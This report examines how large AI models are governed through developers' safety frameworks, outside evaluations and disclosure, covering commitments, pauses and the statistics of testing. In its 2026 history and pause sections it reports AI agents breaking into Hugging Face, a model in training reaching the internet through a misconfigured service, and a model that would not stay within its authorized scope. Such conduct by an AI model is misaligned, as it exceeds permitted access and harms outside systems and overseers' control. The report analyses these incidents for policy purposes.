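# Self-regulation, evaluation and disclosure as a combined way of governing large AI models

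## What self-regulation, evaluation and disclosure are, and how they are meant to fit together

A small number of companies train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This report calls these companies "developers", and those whose models are among the most capable "frontier developers". In the United States, Britain and the European Union, no public authority has to approve such a model before its developer releases it. Three practices, used in combination, mostly govern developers instead. The developer publishes rules for its own conduct (self-regulation), someone tests whether its models and behaviour meet those rules (evaluation), and the results go to people outside the company (disclosure). Any of the three can exist without the others, but governments and developers have treated them as a package since 2023.

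### The information gap

Self-regulation, evaluation and disclosure are combined to address a gap between what developers know about their models and what outsiders know. A developer chooses the training data, observes the model throughout training, runs the internal tests and can study how customers use the product. Users see the model's answers, investors see revenue, and governments see roughly what the company chooses to share. California's governor requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report concludes that frontier developers hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks.

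That would matter less if the developer also bore the damage, but mostly it does not. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who never bought anything from the company, while the company alone gets the revenue from an early release. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from this problem. Its two dozen contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

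Companies in other industries have publicly cast doubt on risks that their own research supported. Bommasani and colleagues recount how tobacco manufacturers funded public statements in 1954 that stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking, while their privately funded research confirmed it. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming quite accurately while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

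The comparison is also inexact because the tobacco companies knew their products were harmful, while an AI developer often doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues explain that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably during training and stay unnoticed until after release. Disclosure gives the public more of what the company knows, but someone has to test the model to find dangers the company doesn't know about.

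### The three parts and their variants

Under self-regulation, a company or industry writes its own rules, monitors its own compliance and can change the rules. A single company does this mainly through its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are due. An industry can regulate itself through joint pledges, or more strongly through a private body that polices its members, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Frontier developers have relied on joint pledges. In a hybrid called enforced self-regulation, the company still writes the rules, but the law requires it to publish and follow them.

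An evaluation is a test or review that produces evidence about a model's abilities, its behaviour or the developer's safeguards. To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators usually define an undesirable behaviour and then try many different ways to get the model to produce it, as Anderljung and colleagues describe. This effort, called elicitation, matters a great deal because a model that doesn't produce the behaviour may be unable to, or the tester may not have tried hard enough. Separate tests measure how controllable the model is, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends.

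The tester can be the developer's own staff, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a private outside evaluator. Sources use the term "third party" differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party assessments" for evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues define the term more strictly. They call an evaluator under contract to the developer a "second party", and value third parties for having no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. By their definition, much of what the industry calls third-party testing is second-party testing. The term "outside evaluator" covers both second and third parties. An audit is narrower than an evaluation in one respect, because it checks a company's claims and practices against a standard,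 using non-public information.

Disclosure means making information about models, tests, safeguards or incidents available to the public or to an authority. The most common document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Some developers also issue periodic risk reports, in which they set out their reasoning about how large the risks are across the whole company.

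A company can disclose information to the public or only to an authority. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards the public, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technology's harms. The arguments for confidentiality are that a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone else build one, and that competitors also read system cards. Under the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies accepted in Seoul in May 2024, companies publish unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In practice, each company decides for itself what is out of proportion. The companies share more detailed material with "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

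### From promise to changed conduct

The three parts are meant to work as a sequence in which a company makes a promise, its model is tested, the results are published, someone with power reacts, and the company changes its conduct. The promise sets a standard for judging the test results and commits the company to act on them. The test provides evidence of whether the company is keeping its promise, which would otherwise be only a statement of intentions. Publication lets others respond to a bad result. Without it, only the company could respond, and it has the most to lose from doing so.

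None of this changes a company's behavior unless someone who can hurt the company reacts, such as a large customer, an investor, a prosecutor, a legislature, or perhaps its own engineers. Bommasani and colleagues hope that once companies publish their safety measures and others verify them, any company that falls behind will attract scrutiny, so that competition pushes standards up. This incentive works only if someone notices the shortfall and has a reason to care.

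In an invented example, a developer promises not to release any model that more than doubles the share of biology students who can write a workable plan for producing a known pathogen, compared with students who have only a search engine. The comparison matters because, as Anderljung and colleagues argue, an ability counts as dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk above what it would be without the model. The developer tests 100 students with a search engine and 100 with the model. Ten succeed in the first group and 24 in the second. The limit was 20, so under its promise the developer may not release the model.

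The company adds a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, repeats the test, gets 12 and releases the model. It publishes the limit and all the success rates in the model's system card. It gives the test tasks in confidence to a government institute, whose staff spend longer trying to get around the filter and reach 22. The institute publishes that figure. A health ministry that was about to buy the product for its hospitals puts the purchase on hold, and the company withdraws the model until a better filter brings the institute's result below 20 as well.

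Small changes to this example could have made the arrangement fail. If the promise had referred to "significant help" instead of a doubling, the company could have argued that a result of 24 students was not significant. If its testers had given up after a few refusals, they might have recorded 12 at the outset, and the company might never have built a filter. If the system card had described the safeguards as adequate without giving figures, the institute would have had nothing to contradict. And if no ministry had been about to sign a contract, the model could have stayed on sale even after the institute published its figure of 22.

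### How the arrangement came about

This combined approach took shape in Washington in July 2023. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) records that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on 21 July. The text of the commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), already combined voluntary promises with testing and publication. The companies would have insiders and independent experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and would publish a report on every significant new release, including the safety evaluations. The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market. Fortune (2023) pointed out the same day that the companies had accepted some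 outside oversight, but that nothing specified who would audit them or hold them accountable. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The first safety frameworks followed within months. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Anthropic and Google had comparable documents by the following spring. At the Seoul summit, a wider group of companies pledged to produce such frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, among them Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds beyond which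 risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy the model at all.

The Seoul text contains almost nothing on reaction, though. Its accountability section is a single paragraph, under which companies should keep their commitments and maintain *internal* governance for doing so. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, a commentator who otherwise welcomed the pledge complained that people paid almost no attention to what was in the existing frameworks or whether the companies were following them.

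In 2025 legislators began to make developers' promises legally binding. California and then New York passed acts that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company (quoted in full in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge, and a voluntary White House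 accord on outside auditors or evaluators followed within weeks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive inside access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Inside access should produce better evidence, but it doesn't give anyone the power to act on it. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

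### Why not a licence

The obvious alternative is licensing, under which a developer would have to satisfy the government before releasing a model, as a drug company does before selling a drug. Self-regulation, evaluation and disclosure instead let the developer release first and others respond afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues also consider licences for development, because a check at release might come too late. Thieves can steal a model before then, and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. They compare a development licence to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before anyone may test it.

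Licensing was a mainstream idea in 2023. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues count it among the four dominant American proposals, along with disclosure, registration and auditing, and attribute the calls for it to Altman, Microsoft and others. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of respondents supported government pre-approval of certain AI systems.

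One obstacle to licensing was that nobody knew what a licence should certify, because in 2023 the field had no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that a regulator with too little expertise would come to depend on the companies it supervised, and that early rules would become fixed while the technology was still changing fast. They thought licensing might be out of proportion to the risk from that year's models. Guha and colleagues add that licensing could protect incumbents from competition, but they are also unenthusiastic about the alternatives. They write that no American agency was in a good position to audit AI systems, and that the independence of private auditors is notoriously hard to secure.

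The better argument for combining self-regulation, evaluation and disclosure is that it helps governments learn. Bommasani and colleagues discuss what an international panel of scientists called the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may act on the wrong risk and those that wait for proof may act too late. Disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting let governments act now while producing evidence for later decisions. For example, a legislature can order a company to publish its thresholds without knowing what the right threshold is. The drawback is that the company still decides whether to release a model, even when a mistake would be irreversible and responding afterwards would be of little use.

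Early supporters described the arrangement as interim, which made that drawback easier to accept. Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be sufficient protection alone. They wanted safety standards that companies did not write by themselves, regulators who could see how models were being developed, and a way to ensure compliance, which could be an authority with power to punish or, for the riskiest models, a licence. The White House also used the phrase "first step", and the companies intended their commitments to last until regulation covering the same issues came into force. At Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the new pledge and said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

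Those measures were not in place at the federal level in the United States by October 2026. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that evaluators have taken on outsized importance because there is no federal push to regulate, and that the president praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

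## What developers promise and what makes them keep it

Without a federal law, the governance of large AI models depends heavily on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. A framework is of little use if it is vague about its thresholds or the safeguards required when they are reached, or if the company can rewrite it whenever its commitments become burdensome.

### From a named risk to a release decision

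A company starts by naming the harms it will plan for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research.

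The company sets a capability threshold for each harm. A model reaches Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher threshold if it could substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could develop a new weapon without recruiting one.

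The threshold for automated research is the closest to being numerical. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company admits that the idea has been hard to define, and in July it revised the definition to specify that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

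Tests then indicate how close a model is to each threshold, and the company compares its safeguards with what the framework requires. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to have whatever its rivals do, and a stronger set that it recommends to the whole industry without promising to adopt it alone. The two sets can differ widely. For automated research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop even its chief executive from misusing a model, while its own plan includes ambitious research projects on security and complete logs of critical development work.

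OpenAI has two levels in each area, "High" and "Critical". A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that same month with stronger safeguards. In November it gave a small group of vetted customers a more specialised model, also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that this model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Even the highest rating therefore changes the conditions of a release but doesn't prevent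 it.

The company's own executives make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. Both must explicitly approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

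Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its edition of September 2025, follows the same pattern with different terms. The table compares the three.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
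| Thresholds | One or two for each harm, described in words | "High" and "Critical" in each area | "Critical capability levels" in each area |
| Due at a threshold | Company's planned safeguards, with the reasoning in periodic risk reports | High: safeguards before release. Critical: also during development | Security measures and a reviewed argument that the release is safe |
| Who decides | Chief executive and scaling officer | Leadership, on the advice of staff | Internal governance bodies |

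Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, although both its rivals have one and cyberattacks were the industry's main concern in 2026. The companies also disagree about manipulation. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, and nobody outside the companies is responsible for deciding which of them is right.

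### How promises change

Every developer can amend its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need its consent. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object beforehand.

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since issuing it in September 2023, including five times in 2026. Some of the revisions look minor, but their timing is awkward. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model, from the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. It explained that theft by a few such people would not add much to the risks the standard addresses. Eight days later it applied the standard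 to a model for the first time. Other revisions tightened the rules. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under an earlier edition of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The company had also committed not to train models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this unconditional pledge because of what Anthropic describes as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that it dropped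 the pledge before this situation had arisen.

The new version still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and it is clear that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic gives up the least by waiting in these two situations. In a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that originally worried people, the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

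In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It publishes risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) covers one such goal, which was to find more ways around the company's weapons filters than all the participants in its reward programme for outside hackers combined. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, nearly three months early, on the basis of its own comparison.

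*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, defends the change by arguing that the old pledge was never as firm as people thought. The company had always been able to revise the policy, and its text had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair reading of the document but a damaging defence, because a promise of this kind is useful only if employees, legislators and rival companies can rely on it, and many of them evidently had. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research institute founded in Oxford, gives no overall verdict because the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, and it values the new reports, though these still rely largely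 on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its risk framework that allows it to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The change must not increase the overall level of risk, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

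The condition about overall risk might be easier to meet than it sounds. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one with similar abilities adds comparatively little danger, and a third adds less. Each company could truthfully say that its own release made hardly any difference, even though together they had lowered the standard. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 edition of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore tied their restraint in some way to what their rivals do, and one careless newcomer could give each of them grounds to relax.

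Vague wording lets a developer avoid a commitment less noticeably than an escape clause does. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch found the 2025 edition more sensibly structured than its predecessor and praised it for covering misaligned models used inside the company. But OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so AI Lab Watch concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had decided to revise the framework again.

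### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score all sixteen companies that had signed by then. They gave points for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model, with an average of 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

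A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still be guarding its models, and security is the area where companies have the best excuse for saying little. But the scores do show that, two years after the pledge, outsiders could not tell whether most signatories were keeping an important part of it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from omitting things that some competitor already did. Hardly any company said in numbers how much risk it would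 tolerate, or at what level of capability it would stop development, and outsiders would need that information to say that a company had broken its word. The criteria are demanding, since aviation had decades to develop its methods, and a low score for a document doesn't directly measure a company's conduct.

Companies do keep some promises in full. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published one for the next model that qualified, Opus 4.6. Keeping that promise took staff time but didn't require the company to give up any sales, so it was an easier test than a promise that does.

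### Why keep a promise that costs money

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive explains why AI companies might adopt responsible practices voluntarily, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

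The mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and developers compete hard for them. It works best for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can copy cheaply. A long delay is expensive and hard to copy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about. His larger objection is that a company has to race for capability to lead by example, and this makes everyone else race too. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that the approach works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

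Employees can punish a company as well as reward it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. More than a hundred protesters gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety addressed them. Companies also fear regulation, and an industry that behaves well gives legislators less reason to step in. This motive weakens when a law seems unlikely anyway, as a federal law did in the United States that autumn.

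The cost of falling behind works against all this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-week delay costs a company $4 billion in sales if its rival keeps selling, but only $1 billion if the rival waits too. Breaking the promise would cost it $2 billion in departing staff and lost trust. The company will then keep its word if it expects the rival to wait, and break it if it doesn't. If the rival faces the same figures, both waiting and both rushing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. This part of the argument for conditional promises is sound. It also suggests either giving each company a way to see that the other is waiting, or making the promise more expensive to break.

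### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried self-regulation with and without such remedies. The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association agreed to follow codes of conduct on pollution and safety. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no one for breaking the codes and did not have outsiders check compliance.

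King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each company's emissions with what would be expected for its size and line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members and cleaned up more slowly after the programme began. Companies with a poor record apparently had the most to gain from the programme's good name, and no sanction stopped them from benefiting from it without cleaning up. Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, but the result is hard to read as a success.

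The nuclear industry did better. American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that INPO succeeded because another serious accident at any plant might have led the public to demand the closure of all of them. Each operator therefore had a selfish interest in the safety of the others. INPO sends experienced engineers into every plant, grades it, and presents the grades to a meeting of the industry's chief executives. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

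Even there, peer pressure had its limits, and the federal regulator's power to close a plant backed everything INPO did. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the owner's management to the company's board, which helped to force out the people at the top.

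Like the reactor operators, AI developers come under suspicion when one of them has an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people asked whether the whole industry was moving too fast, and Anthropic faced that question along with OpenAI. But developers compete for the same customers, whereas a power company in the 1980s had a captive market in its own region and lost nothing by helping a distant plant run safely. One AI company's accident may therefore bring its rivals business as well as suspicion. Developers also compete on the speed of research, so letting a rival's engineers look around can give away an advantage. On present evidence, the shared danger in AI is real but weaker than the one that held INPO together, and AI has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, which had the power to shut a plant.

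### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers have voluntarily slowed down since the summer of 2026. Until then, one could doubt that any would. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. On 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, according to the company's account, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

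These decisions cost money. OpenAI conceded in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that requiring stronger evidence about a model's behaviour at every stage of training slows its releases. The monitoring it introduced over the summer adds about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to Constantin. But OpenAI acted after its models had already escaped their limits, which shows that it will stop when something has visibly gone wrong. It is unclear whether it would stop because a test result had crossed a threshold in its framework. Its handling of the Critical rating suggests that it would look for safeguards that allow it to continue.

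Anthropic's pause is more interesting, because Amodei described it as proactive. On 30 November he announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It would use the time to protect its model weights better and to move more than a hundred people from building models to safety and security work. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when one might have expected investor pressure to be strongest. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

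A rise on a single morning is weak evidence that investors reward caution. There were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have seen a pause as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. Still, the rise is evidence against the view that investors will punish any delay.

Amodei proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the length it wants required of everyone. The difference suggests how far a company will restrain itself without an agreement, and it is about what one would expect from Anthropic's argument about collective action.

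Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its general pledge to do so. Its executives chose to pause, and they can extend the pause in January or end it. The episode is good evidence that a leading developer has room to slow down, at least for some weeks. But it does little to show that written promises bind developers, since nobody has pointed to a clause in the policy that required the pause.

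### The White House Accord and the idea of a standards body

The promise with the most prominent signatories is also among the shortest. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its text, under which each company commits itself to four layers of control:

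- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Banks divide responsibilities in a similar way, and the design is sensible for a company's internal organisation, but it leaves out a great deal as a promise to the public. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended, so weak controls could pass as long as they functioned. None of the four layers includes a capability threshold, a condition for stopping, or a duty to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a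 common auditor or a single testing method, although they will meet regularly to develop standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirements. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hopeful in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that broke its promises, because the companies made them in public. It also welcomes letting companies choose their own auditors, which it sees as less rigid than government licensing. However, companies that choose and pay their own auditors have a reason to prefer lenient ones. A deception case also needs a promise specific enough to prove that the company broke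 it, and "robust internal controls" is not very specific.

The administration had been moving towards closer scrutiny. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and the law firm reads the accord as a step away from that scrutiny. Developers are also making new pledges abroad. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the call.

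A standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an idea also under discussion in 2026, would address several of these gaps. It could write one set of rules for every developer and send in its own examiners, which would let each company see whether its rivals were holding back. FINRA can do this to American brokers because the law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to be members. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. An AI body with similar rules and examiners but voluntary membership would be closer to Responsible Care, because a developer could resign as soon as it received a serious fine.

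## What evaluations can show about a model

A capability threshold can bind a developer only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. To find out, evaluators have to give the model tasks and infer from the results what it could or would do in other situations. They can't tell by inspecting the model, because researchers understand only a little of how its billions of learned numbers produce its answers.

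### From a feared harm to a decision

Evaluators can't directly test for the harms that worry them most, such as a novice using a model to make a biological weapon. Instead, they use safe tasks that require some of the same skills. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes many of these tasks. Anthropic measured how much the models helped people who were working out how to acquire a biological weapon, set the models long virology tasks, had experts probe them, and tested whether the models could get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders.

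Each evaluation task tests only some of the steps in making a weapon. A model that answers virology questions well may be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying, so evaluators have to draw conclusions from several partial results.

The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator chooses a version of the model, writes the instructions, supplies tools and decides how many attempts to allow. For dangerous subjects, evaluators often use a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. Human experts, an answer key or another AI model then score the results.

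The evaluator compares the score with a baseline, such as the performance of people without the model, and then with the threshold. The second comparison is harder because developers mostly describe their thresholds in words, and no formula converts a virology score into a finding that a model could replace a leading specialist. Finally, the developer decides what to do. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help its threshold described, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. A developer under more commercial pressure might not treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution.

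Tests of ability measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Tests of behaviour measure what the model tends to do when it has a choice, for example whether it lies about a task it failed to finish. Tests of safeguards measure whether a determined attacker can get past refusals and filters. The same model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards used in the product, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but that Anthropic found no critical way around the product's cybersecurity safeguards.

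A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, because it would not use that ability, or because safeguards would stop anyone from misusing it. As models improve, developers can make the first argument for fewer harms. They then depend on tests of behaviour and safeguards, which require evaluators to anticipate situations and attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

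### Why a clean result proves less than a bad one

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50, which is 5 percent when p is about 5.8 percent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 5.8 percent. At that rate, a user who made 20 attempts would have about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

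More attempts lower the upper limit on the model's success rate, but slowly. An evaluator needs 299 failures in a row to bring it down to 1 percent, and nearly 3,000 for 0.1 percent.

The limit also applies only to the test as the evaluator ran it. If a confusing instruction caused all 50 failures, the attempts were not independent, and the evaluator has learned little more than one attempt would have shown. Repeating the test does not show how the model would have done with better instructions or tools, or on a different task that leads to the same harm.

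A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task, even if it fails many times afterwards. An apparent success may be mistaken, because the grader accepted a faulty answer or the model saw the solution during training, but the evaluator can inspect the answer for such errors. To be equally sure that the model can't do the task, the evaluator would have to try every other way of getting it to succeed.

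### Where the measurements go wrong

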